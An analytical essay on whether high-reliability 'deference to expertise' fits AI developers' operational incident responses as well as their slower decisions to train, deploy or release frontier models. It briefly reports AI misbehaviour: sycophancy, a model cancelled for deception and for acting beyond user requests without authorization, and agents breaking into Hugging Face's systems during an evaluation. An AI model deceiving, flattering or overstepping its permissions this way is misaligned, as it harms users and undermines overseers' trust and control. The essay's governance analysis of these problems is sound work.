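# Deference to expertise in real-time operations and in decisions to train or release AI models

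## Two kinds of decision at an AI developer

Deference to expertise is the principle that a decision should pass to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Researchers described the practice in organizations that run dangerous technology with very few serious failures, such as aircraft carriers and air-traffic control centres. Some writers on AI safety now recommend it to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have emergencies, as aircraft carriers do, but they make their most serious decisions over weeks or months.

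Suppose an on-call engineer at one of these companies gets an alert at three in the morning. A model that thousands of customers use has started deleting files that nobody asked it to touch. The engineer has the logs open, has reproduced the behaviour twice, and can take the model offline with one command. That will cut off every customer, including those for whom the model is working well, but the deletions will continue if the engineer waits for somebody more senior to wake up and read the same logs.

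Some months later, executives at the same company meet to decide whether to release the model's successor. They have three weeks of test results. The new model does better than the old one on most tasks, but somewhat worse on tests of whether it truthfully reports what it has done. Customers haven't used it yet, so it isn't harming any of them while the executives decide. The executives can ask for another week of tests or call in the people who ran the first ones.

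Most people would leave the first decision to the engineer, who knows more about the problem than anyone else available at that hour. Every minute of delay does damage, and the company can reverse a mistaken shutdown by morning. The second decision is harder to assign. Many people each know something about the new model: one team ran the honesty tests, another tried to break the safeguards, and the sales staff know what customers will want to do with it. The company has time to hear them all, so it need not leave the choice to whoever is nearest. The testers can estimate how often the model will mislead its users, but somebody still has to judge whether that rate is acceptable. On the other hand, a rule of deference to expertise would restrain executives who have a launch date to meet and know less than their staff.

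Both decisions have real counterparts. In 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. The software developer Simon Willison compared the company's fuller account of the episode to the report engineers write after an outage. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that in the first hours of a more serious incident, the response team secure the logs, record which versions of the model are involved and pause access where possible, before anyone's preferred explanation becomes the official one. According to the essay, the developer has the fastest access to the technical evidence during those hours.

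A closer match for the release decision came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked of it without checking back, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Pearl (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had improved on "laziness" but got worse at honesty and at seeking authorization, so somebody at OpenAI had to weigh the improvement against the two regressions.

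### Training runs, internal deployment and release

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on a very large body of data. Developers then refine the model for particular tasks, which they call post-training. heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from this later stage. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A developer must decide whether to start a run, and can also decide to interrupt one or postpone the next.

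OpenAI made both kinds of decision in the summer of 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it hardened its training infrastructure. It kept some larger reinforcement-learning runs on hold for longer, wrote stricter requirements for them, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

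A release, or launch, makes a model available to users outside the developer as a standalone model, an application or a service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several ways to do this. A developer can release a model gradually, restrict who gets access, or keep the model on its own servers and let users reach it from there. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, in stages. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers were due to get it within days. OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. The executives in the example above could therefore stage or restrict a release, as well as approve or reject it outright.

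Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it. The usual definition covers only models that the developer keeps to itself. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately define an internally deployed model differently, as one that performs "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, whether or not the public can use the model. This includes cases that the usual definition misses, because a publicly sold model may also be writing the code that trains its successor. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of that model's own development.

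The decision to allow internal use of a model can matter as much as the decision to release it. A model with access to training systems can do damage before any customer has seen it, and few outsiders are in a position to object. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), public scrutiny of a released model often pushes the company to fix the model's faults, while internal use brings no such pressure. Some developers require models to pass a check before internal use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend before staff may use it.

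### Who has a say

Companies divide this work differently, but most have a few groups in common. Researchers design and monitor the training runs. Safety staff test models for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, build safeguards, and advise on whether these are good enough. Product staff work out what customers need and plan the launch. Executives settle disputes among these groups and commit the money. The board of directors oversees the executives and can replace the chief executive, but it relies on the executives for much of its information.

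*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks every developer to name the person who can halt a training run, a deployment or an agent that is already running. Someone who may only recommend a halt, ask for a delay or publish concerns does not count. The paper argues that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. Companies build and decide, while independent evaluators can inspect and warn. This argument concerns the industry as a whole, and individual developers' written procedures differ in how much power they give to internal safety staff.

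Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Well before the executives meet, other people have chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Any of these choices can shape what the executives see. An evaluator who leaves out a test has influenced the release, even without a formal vote on it.

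### High-reliability organizations and their five principles

A high-reliability organization (HRO) is one that runs a hazardous technology with very few serious failures over long periods. The organizational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, drawing on field studies of flight decks, air-traffic control and electric power, condensed what such organizations do into five principles. In outline, and following the account that Weick and Sutcliffe give in *Managing the Unexpected* (2015), they are these:

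1. Preoccupation with failure. People look for small errors and symptoms of malfunction that could grow, and they guard against complacency when things go well.
2. Reluctance to simplify. People distrust the first tidy explanation and keep more of the detail in view than seems necessary.
3. Sensitivity to operations. People attend to the work as it is going on, whatever the plan says, so that they notice anomalies while these are still easy to deal with.
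4. Commitment to resilience. People assume that some errors will get through, and they build up the ability to contain them and recover.
5. Deference to expertise. People on the front line make decisions, and authority "migrates" to whoever knows most about the problem, however junior that person is.

In the fifth principle, "expertise" means knowledge of the problem at hand, which a junior person may have when a distinguished one does not. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, tells hospitals that the expert may be the person closest to the safety threat, who need not have the highest status. The engineer with the logs open fits that description, but it is much less clear who at the release meeting is closest to the threat.

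Accounts of the principle also differ on when it applies. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary adapted from the 2001 edition of Weick and Sutcliffe's book and circulated by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, describes rigid hierarchies as loosening "especially during high tempo periods", which leaves room for some loosening at other times. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which applies HRO ideas to how AI safety research is done, refers to "deference to expertise in crises", but its example is bringing in outside experts to criticise research. Such criticism is useful in a crisis, but researchers can also schedule it months ahead.

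The two kinds of decision also differ in what the expert gets to do. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), an early attempt to apply the five principles to AI, calls the fifth "under-specification of structures" and includes two powers in it. Every team member may make decisions within their own expertise, and anyone may raise an alarm and halt operations. The second power is a stop authority, the right to halt or block an action but not to order it. The two powers are equivalent for the engineer at three in the morning, whose only decision is whether to stop. They differ at the release meeting, where a safety researcher with a stop authority could block the launch but could not order one over the executives' objections.

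### Operational and strategic decisions

The engineer faces an operational decision, which is made while a system is running, in response to events, with seconds to hours to act. The executives face a strategic decision, which is a planned choice about whether to create, release or continue with a system, with days to months to deliberate. Strategic decisions include both starting a training run and releasing the resulting system, and the term as used here does not refer to markets or rivals.

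The release of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the slower pace. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, the company announced that the model met the critical threshold but that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it launched the model two days later. OpenAI had almost four weeks between the first public warning and the launch to gather evidence and debate it.

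Companies may still disagree after their experts have spent four weeks on a question. In the middle of that August, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue without slowing down. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) described the two as publicly diverging on how to manage risk. They had different models and different safeguards, so both may have been right. An outsider who wanted to defer to the experts would still have had to decide which experts to defer to and about which model.

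Some decisions have features of both kinds. OpenAI's two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident was a response to an event, as operational decisions are. But the company had days to consider how long the pause should last and what had to change before work resumed.

Weick and Sutcliffe also apply deference to expertise to slower decisions. Their book opens with Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in September 2008 after years of increasingly risky mortgage lending. In spring 2005 its chief risk officer, James Vanasek, wrote to the executive committee that the bank was thinking of taking on more risk "at exactly the wrong point". The executives did not heed the warning, and Vanasek resigned soon afterwards. From late 2007 the bank shut his successor, Ron Cathcart, out of board meetings. Weick and Sutcliffe count the sidelining of these risk officers as a loss of deference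 to expertise, although the executives had years to decide, while a flight-deck crew has seconds. It is easier to agree that the executives should have listened than to say whether Vanasek should have had the final decision on the bank's lending, the power to block it, or only a hearing that they could not brush aside.

It is similarly unclear whether deference to expertise carries over from operational decisions to strategic ones, such as those made in the AI developer's release meeting, and what should replace it if it does not.

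## How authority passes to experts in high-reliability organizations

Deference to expertise began as a description of how sailors and officers behaved on American warships. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. The sociologist Charles Perrow had recently argued that some technologies make accidents "normal", because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads before anybody understands it. The Berkeley group wanted to know why a few organizations seemed to avoid such accidents.

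### The Berkeley field studies

The group picked the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air-traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) say in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that they were studying how the utility managed its power grid. Looking back after thirty years, Roberts (2018) instead names the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The project began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations concluded that they faced the same challenges.

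Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because researchers can't write the questions without already knowing roughly what is going on. Instead, the team watched people work on the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise, under four captains in all, during training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also observed the first sea trials of a third carrier, the Theodore Roosevelt.

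To describe the job, a senior officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco airport with one short runway that rocks, where planes take off and land at the same time and at half the usual interval. Live bombs are scattered around, and the staff are twenty-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an aircraft close up.

The researchers' best figures are for the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft's hook to stop it. Four engines control the cables, and crews must set each one for the aircraft's weight and speed. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can pull the hook out. If the setting is too light, the aircraft may roll off the end of the deck into the sea. On a heavy day, crews made 600 to 1,000 settings for 150 to 250 landings. The Enterprise took its 250,000th landing in April 1987, during the team's visit. By then crews had made about a million settings,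 with no record of a wrong one causing the loss of an aircraft.

Experienced personnel guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years. The Navy didn't document errors corrected in time, so we can learn from these figures how rarely mistakes got through, but very little about how often crews made them. Cross-checking must be a large part of why so few got through. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, two other stations repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen people listened in for anything out of place.

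### Routine, high-tempo and emergency operations

The ship often ran on formal orders and salutes, as Rochlin and colleagues had expected, but flight operations worked differently. Events on the flight deck "can happen too quickly to allow for appeals through a chain of command", they wrote. Even the most junior sailor on deck therefore had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations at once if something looked wrong. Superiors might later review or criticise the decision, but they would not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

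In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini distinguish three modes of operation, each with its own pattern of authority.

In the routine mode the organization is a bureaucracy. People follow standard procedures, and subordinates obey their superiors.

The high-tempo mode begins when the load rises, such as when many aircraft return to the ship together or traffic gets heavier over an airport. Rank then matters less, and officers follow the lead of people who know the task better, often chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists with long service in one trade. In an air-traffic control centre, colleagues gather round the controller with the heaviest traffic and help watch it. The formal hierarchy returns when the load drops.

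The emergency mode begins when people recognise a particular dangerous event, such as a fire on deck. Everyone takes up a role that the organization assigned and rehearsed beforehand and obeys the designated leader, so nobody has to work out on the spot who knows most.

Later summaries tend to merge the emergency mode with the high-tempo one. Roberts writes that decisions move to people with expertise "in emergencies and high-tempo operations", and that decision making is hierarchical during routine operations. *A Study Investigating How the Characteristics of High Reliability Organisations Can Be Measured in Australian Construction* mentions only emergencies, after which decisions revert to the hierarchy. In La Porte and Consolini's scheme, though, authority moves most freely in the high-tempo mode, because people follow a drill in an emergency. The difference matters little for a crew that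 has practised for every likely emergency, but more for an organization that has no drill for what has just happened and must find its expert during the trouble.

All of these accounts tie the principle to the pace of events. The person nearest to a fast-moving problem often has information that nobody else has, and it may be out of date by the time it has gone up the chain of command and an answer has come back. *Striving for safety*, a paper on decisions in systems that combine people and machines, makes this argument by comparison with military practice, where commanders set the overall goals and officers in the field choose the actions because they can see the local situation.

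Roberts reports a similar division of labour, called "management by exception", among the early findings. Managers concentrate on strategy and leave operational decisions to others close to the work. They monitor those decisions and intervene only when they see something about to go wrong. Roberts also reproduces Rochlin's 1993 criteria for defining an HRO, one of which is that the organization must manage its activities and technologies in real time. By that criterion, an organization that made all its serious decisions at leisure would not be an HRO.

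### How the carriers planned the next day's flights

The carriers also had slower decisions to make. Each day, people from many units had to agree on the next day's flying programme, weighing the ship's mission against training, flight time, maintenance, weapons and the handling of aircraft on a crowded deck. Rochlin and colleagues found that they did this largely by arguing, in person and over the telephone. Most officers resisted demands that would compromise the safety or future performance of their own units, and also pressed other units for as much support as they could get. A superior settled the matter by direct order only when the units reached an impasse, which was rare.

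The officers planning the next day's flights had no single expert to defer to. On deck, one sailor may see a hazard that everyone else has missed, but knowledge about tomorrow's flights is spread across the ship. The maintenance staff know which aircraft need work, and the squadrons know which pilots need practice. Knowing about engines is not enough to decide how many training flights a repair is worth, so the officers bargained, and a superior could decide if they failed to agree.

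Even so, rank did not dominate planning. Rochlin and colleagues describe it, like flight operations, as relatively "flat" and collegial, so Roberts's later formula of hierarchy in routine times looks too simple. The need for speed explains why a sailor may stop the flights without asking, but not why officers with hours to spare argued almost as equals. Their incentives may be part of the explanation. Officers of the same rank competed for good ratings, but each stood to gain if the ship as a whole did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information. The researchers also thought that rank helped, because a clear and stable hierarchy left less jealousy to get in the way of an argument.

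### From an observation to a general principle

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned the Berkeley observations into a theory of how people in reliable organizations think and act. According to *Organizing for High Reliability*, the Field Guide's summary of their paper, earlier work had catalogued the conditions under which reliable organizations operate, while the 1999 paper described what people in them do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing into disasters. The paper named five processes that together produce "mindfulness", a detailed awareness of what is happening combined with the capacity to act on it.

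The fifth process was originally called "underspecification of structures". The organization leaves its lines of authority partly open so that a decision can reach whoever has the relevant knowledge. Weick and Sutcliffe renamed the process "deference to expertise" in *Managing the Unexpected*, though Dietterich kept the old name when he applied the theory to AI. The new name sounds like an instruction to people rather than a description of the organization's structure, so a manager in any organization can try to follow it.

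The Field Guide adds that the process works only if people of low status can speak and act on what they notice without waiting for permission, a condition that the new name leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, a sailor's report of a lost tool grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation.

By the 2007 edition of their book, Weick and Sutcliffe state the principle without limiting it to busy periods. They quote earlier research on aircraft carriers, where decisions "search" for the expert because the problem is unique and the decision has to be accurate. Neither reason depends on speed, so both can apply when the deadline is a month away.

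Their main example is nonetheless a fast-moving event. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico lit a planned fire to clear 300 acres of fuel near the Cerro Grande summit. By three in the morning the burn boss, Mike Powell, had six people left to hold a fire that was more active than expected. He asked the regional dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher, a temporary stand-in, replied that the request would have to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and two hours later the fire escaped. That Sunday, high winds drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. Weick and Sutcliffe fault the dispatcher for deferring to authority instead of to Powell, who was at the fire and was the expert on it.

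The burn plan also contained a mistake. Powell had rated the burn's difficulty on a scale that somebody had wrongly posted on the internet, and the result was low to moderate complexity. The correct scale would have given moderate to high, which would have called for more firefighters, and Powell was not qualified to run a high-complexity burn. He completed the ratings weeks ahead, and nobody looked at them again on the day of the burn. An expert with the power to overrule the plan might have caught the mistake. But Weick and Sutcliffe discuss it under a different principle, reluctance to simplify, and apply deference to expertise only to what happened after the fire was lit.

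This fits how they sort the five principles. The first three (preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations) help an organization anticipate trouble. The other two, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise, help it contain trouble that has already begun. Timothy Vogus, a management scholar who trained under both of them, divides the principles the same way in *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025), an interview with the US healthcare agency AHRQ. His example of deference is the trauma team, whose members pass the lead to one another as an urgent case develops.

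HRO authors don't always keep to this division. Vogus also describes a heart clinic that kept starting procedures without a full patient history, though staff had been pointing this out. He calls the failure to listen to them a lack of deference to expertise. In a children's intensive care unit, a new leader had everyone defer to the respiratory therapists on all questions of breathing, even when a higher-status doctor was present. Neither case depends on an emergency. In the clinic, deference means listening to staff who report a problem, and in the intensive care unit it is a standing division of labour, much like giving the legal department the last word on contracts. Both ideas are milder and easier to apply elsewhere than authority that moves in mid-crisis, though the same term is used for all three.

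Weick and Sutcliffe wanted other organizations to use the principles too. They argue that every organization has beliefs about its hazards, takes precautions based on those beliefs, and overlooks events that don't fit them. Serious trouble also tends to start small in every organization, and HROs differ mainly in noticing it earlier. Some managers complain that day-to-day "firefighting" keeps them from writing strategy. In an article for business readers, Weick and Sutcliffe reply that the firefighting may be among the managers' best investments. This argument gives any company a reason to watch for small failures, but much less reason to think that the best-informed person should decide its strategy, which is a separate matter from noticing what has gone wrong.

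Weick and Sutcliffe do see a danger in deferring too much. Paul Gleason, a celebrated firefighter, took over at Cerro Grande on the Friday morning. They raise the remote possibility that others became less watchful because they assumed a man of his stature would notice anything wrong.

### The conditions behind the practice

The organizations in the field studies had relatively stable technical processes, which their staff understood well. La Porte and Consolini wrote that HROs make decisions "in a context of nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Deference is easier when almost everything about a task is known, because colleagues can tell who has mastered it and can soon see whether that person was right.

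Weick and Sutcliffe, by contrast, write that the people who run these systems have "an incomplete understanding" of them. The observations on the carriers suggest how both could be true. Knowledge was nearly complete for each job but patchy for the ship as a whole. According to Rochlin and colleagues, nobody on or off the ship could know the content and sequence of every task, and probably no one in the Navy was familiar with them all. Yet for each task there were people who had done it hundreds of times.

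Constant practice kept it that way. Almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so, and half the officers left each year, so the crew was always teaching newcomers. The researchers compared the ship to "one gigantic school". Manuals covered single tasks in detail but gave little guidance on how to fit them together, which crews learned at sea. A deployment of six to eight months included 8,000 to 10,000 landings, each with an immediate and visible result. The Navy saved money on one carrier by cutting two weeks from training before deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

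Finally, La Porte and Consolini report an unequivocal consensus in HROs that safety and performance both come first. A sailor who stops the flights then only has to judge whether the deck is safe, because everyone already accepts that an unsafe deck is reason enough to stop. Rochlin and colleagues expected this to be harder in war, when the balance between safety and effectiveness shifts. They also noticed that even in peacetime the Navy was reluctant to say "we're not ready" until very late.

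### Objections from safety engineering

Engineers have sharply criticized HRO theory. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that researchers observed these practices in unusually favourable conditions and then recommended them to organizations that lack those conditions. They point out that ordinary safety engineering can lower the risk fairly easily where technical knowledge is complete. For most hazardous technologies that knowledge is incomplete, and society is usually unwilling to wait decades for it. Companies that compete on innovation also can't keep their processes stable.

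They also think that people agreed on goals because it was peacetime. A carrier on exercise could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences, so, they argue, nothing conflicted with safety. This is overstated, because even in peacetime the officers who negotiated the next day's programme traded safety and maintenance against flying time every day. But postponing an exercise does less harm than losing a battle or a market, and it is easier to let a junior sailor stop the work when a delay matters little.

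A more basic objection is that the researchers started from organizations with good safety records and looked for what these had in common. This method, known as selecting on the dependent variable, can't show that the common practices caused the good records, because organizations with bad records may have the same practices. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also doubt that the carriers' record is so good. They write that the accident rate for carrier landings is high compared with many other high-risk activities, though they give no figures.

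Leveson and colleagues also argue that HRO theory assumes people on the front line have the knowledge they need, and sometimes they don't. Operators have prevented some accidents and caused others by ignoring procedures, and usually only hindsight shows whether they were right to. For example, when a pilot sees danger on the runway, pulling up to go round again is plainly the right decision from the cockpit. But at busy airports, pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, which they had no way of knowing about. The solution is to change the landing procedures or the layout of the runways, since better-informed pilots can't fix the problem. For decisions that must be fast, Leveson and colleagues prefer responses designed in advance by people with a view of the whole system and then practised by front-line staff. The emergency mode that La Porte and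 Consolini describe already works much like this.

Dulac and colleagues apply the point to slower decisions, which they find "more interesting". HRO researchers had praised a rule under which anyone who sees a problem owns it until they solve it or someone who can solve it takes over. Dulac and colleagues argue that this rule works only where the parts of a system are loosely connected, so that one person's fix doesn't upset someone else's work. They give the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987 as a contrasting case. Different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices would affect the others' work. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who made it, but together they led to the accident.

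Leveson and colleagues also noticed that a junior sailor on deck may abort a landing but may not order one. Aborting puts the aircraft in a state that is safe from the hazard in question, and almost always safe overall, because there is usually little other traffic around a carrier. The sailor therefore doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. The same authority would be far riskier where there is no safe state to fall back on, or where stopping creates its own danger, as at the busy airport.

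Junior people on the carriers did more than halt operations on the flight deck. Rochlin and colleagues found that relatively junior officers were nominally responsible for crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, the room where the crew directs combat. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, a study of two nuclear-powered carriers, likewise found that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. But the officers in the Combat Direction Center worked under considerable supervision, even in calm periods. Several people were there "just watching", and each task had a backup elsewhere on the ship or in the battle group. The Navy seems to have let the most junior sailors act alone only to halt operations, and to have supervised the use of wider powers.

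HRO researchers have conceded much of the criticism. Roberts accepts that most work in the field still selects on the dependent variable. She adds that the Berkeley team studied only parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations within a ship within a navy, and may have been "solving the wrong problem precisely". The researchers have a better answer to the criticism about front-line knowledge. Under management by exception, the person on the spot needn't know everything because somebody with a wider view is watching and can step in. This works only if the supervisor has time to notice and intervene, and if it is possible for someone to have that wider view.

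Vogus concedes that the first HROs were already reliable when researchers arrived, and that it was not clear how they had become so. He also cites newer evidence from hospitals, where high-reliability practices are associated with fewer medication errors and patient falls, but he would like to see randomised trials. Performance in the children's intensive care unit improved when the new leader introduced the practices and fell again after that leader left, which suggests that the practices helped. But the leader had also started rounds that brought the different professions together, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from deferring to the respiratory therapists.

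## What separates an operational decision from a strategic one

The sailor who stops the flights has seconds to decide, while the officers on the same ship have hours to argue over tomorrow's programme. Besides the time available, operational and strategic decisions tend to differ in the consequences of delay, whether anyone can undo the decision, who has the relevant information, and how soon the decision-makers discover a mistake.

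### Five differences

An organization can sometimes create more time for a decision. Marais (2005) notes in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that air-traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart, which lets them correct their own mistakes before anybody is in danger. An AI developer could similarly gain time by letting a new agent work only on copies of customers' files. An engineer alerted at three in the morning could then wait for a second opinion.

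Delay may do little harm even when the deadline is short. If a tester finds a fault at midnight and the launch event is at nine in the morning, the executives have nine hours to decide, but they can also postpone the event with some embarrassment. The engineer whose model is deleting files doesn't have that option, because the model will delete more files during any delay.

Reversibility is another reason to let the engineer act, since the company can undo a shutdown but may not be able to undo the deletions. At the release meeting, postponing is the option the executives can most easily reverse, though its disadvantages grow the longer it lasts.

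The engineer's logs go out of date within minutes, but test results for an unreleased model will be just as accurate next week, and several teams can compare theirs. The company therefore loses little by passing the results up to senior management, apart from whatever the summaries leave out.

Finally, the engineer sees within minutes whether the deletions have stopped. Executives who release a model may wait months to learn whether they were right, and those who shelve one may never learn, because nobody sees how it would have behaved. Marais points out that organizations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A release that sells well and does slow harm will therefore look like a success for some time. Slow feedback also makes it harder to tell who the experts are, because a release committee, unlike a carrier's crew, makes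 few decisions and often can't tell which of them were good.

These differences usually go together, but not always. In the summer of 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into suspicious activity by AI agents and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had noticed similar behaviour a month before, and OpenAI acknowledged the missed warnings only weeks later, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Judged by its timing, this was an operational decision. But the relevant information was spread over two teams and several weeks, as it often is before a release, and the mistake took time to become apparent.

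### When a review is worth the delay

A short calculation combines most of these differences. Suppose that the person on the spot would get a decision wrong with probability e₁, and that a review by others would change this to e₂. Let S be the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of each minute or week of delay, and T the length of the delay. A review is worth having when

(e₁ − e₂) × S > c × T

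The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, and the right side is the cost of waiting for it.

Suppose a mistake would do 100 units of harm, and a review would cut the chance of one from 10% to 4%. The review then prevents 6 units of harm on average. In an operational decision, the review might take ten minutes, with each minute of delay doing 1 unit of harm. Waiting would do 10 units of harm, more than the review prevents, so the person on the spot should decide. For a strategic decision, such as whether to release a model, the review might take two weeks and each week of delay might do 1 unit of harm. The company should then hold the review, because waiting would do only 2 units of harm. The person on the spot is equally expert in both cases, and only the harm from the delay differs.

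Higher stakes favour review if nothing else changes. With 1,000 units at risk, the ten-minute review would save 60 units, and the delay would still cause a loss of 10. In an emergency, however, the loss from delay usually rises with the stakes, because each minute of deletion destroys more value when the files are worth more.

Review doesn't always reduce errors, either. An executive who reads stale logs may do worse than the engineer, and then the review isn't worth having even if it causes no delay. The same is true of a release meeting where executives overrule testers who understand the model better. Extra time helps only if the company uses it to bring in knowledge that the original decision-maker lacked.

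The person on the spot can often stop first and ask for a review afterwards. Taking the model offline ends the deletions, so each further minute does much less harm. Bringing it back is a separate decision, and the company can take longer over it. OpenAI followed the same order when it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in.

The result also depends on whose losses count. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when to publish AI models, in which the developer weighs its profits against only the share of the harm that it bears. If the company in the two-week example bears a quarter of the harm from a mistake, the review saves it 1.5 units instead of 6. It still loses 2 units by waiting, so it will skip a review that would have benefited everyone taken together. Commey notes that a developer can also restrict a model too much, because restricted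 access protects its subscription revenue.

### Competition and the cost of delay

In the two-week example, the review is no longer worthwhile once each week of delay causes a loss of more than 3 units. A company that expects to lose customers or investors to a faster rival may well estimate a larger loss than that. Its release decision then looks like the engineer's under this calculation, even though the unreleased model isn't harming anyone while the executives talk.

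People in the industry describe this pressure as severe. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of the company's top models in September had come "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

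The size of such costs is harder to judge. Google's chief executive had said that its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June 2026. It had still not been released in early September, when Fortune (2026) reported that Google's best model had fallen to tenth place on a widely watched index and that Meta's head of AI was publicly mocking the company. By 18 November a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). One of the two models ahead of it came from OpenAI, which had paused in September. Both companies may have permanently lost customers, which a ranking would not show, but both were near the top of the index in November.

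Companies create some of the urgency themselves, for example by announcing a launch date before the tests are finished. More of it comes from competition between them. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. If all the companies delayed by two weeks, each would keep its position, and the remaining drawback would be that users got better models two weeks later.

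Some developers are now discussing how to do this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text, partly as a basis for "common limits" that no developer would cross until monitoring had improved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in the measure. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, so developers could respond to a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. They would then compete there, and waiting would put a developer at as much of a disadvantage as before. The developers would also have to agree on a common scale. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a comparison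 that ignored this would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit.

The urgency is real for each company, even though the companies jointly create most of it. But it differs from the engineer's urgency in who has the relevant knowledge, which matters for deference to expertise. The engineer decides alone partly because the engineer has the logs. A rival's launch may force executives to decide sooner, but the knowledge they need is still spread among the honesty testers, the security staff and the sales team.

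### Waiting when an act cannot be undone

Delay allows better judgement of the evidence at hand, and it can also bring new evidence. New evidence is most valuable when an action can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can itself be a reason to restrict an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents the argument in its simplest form.

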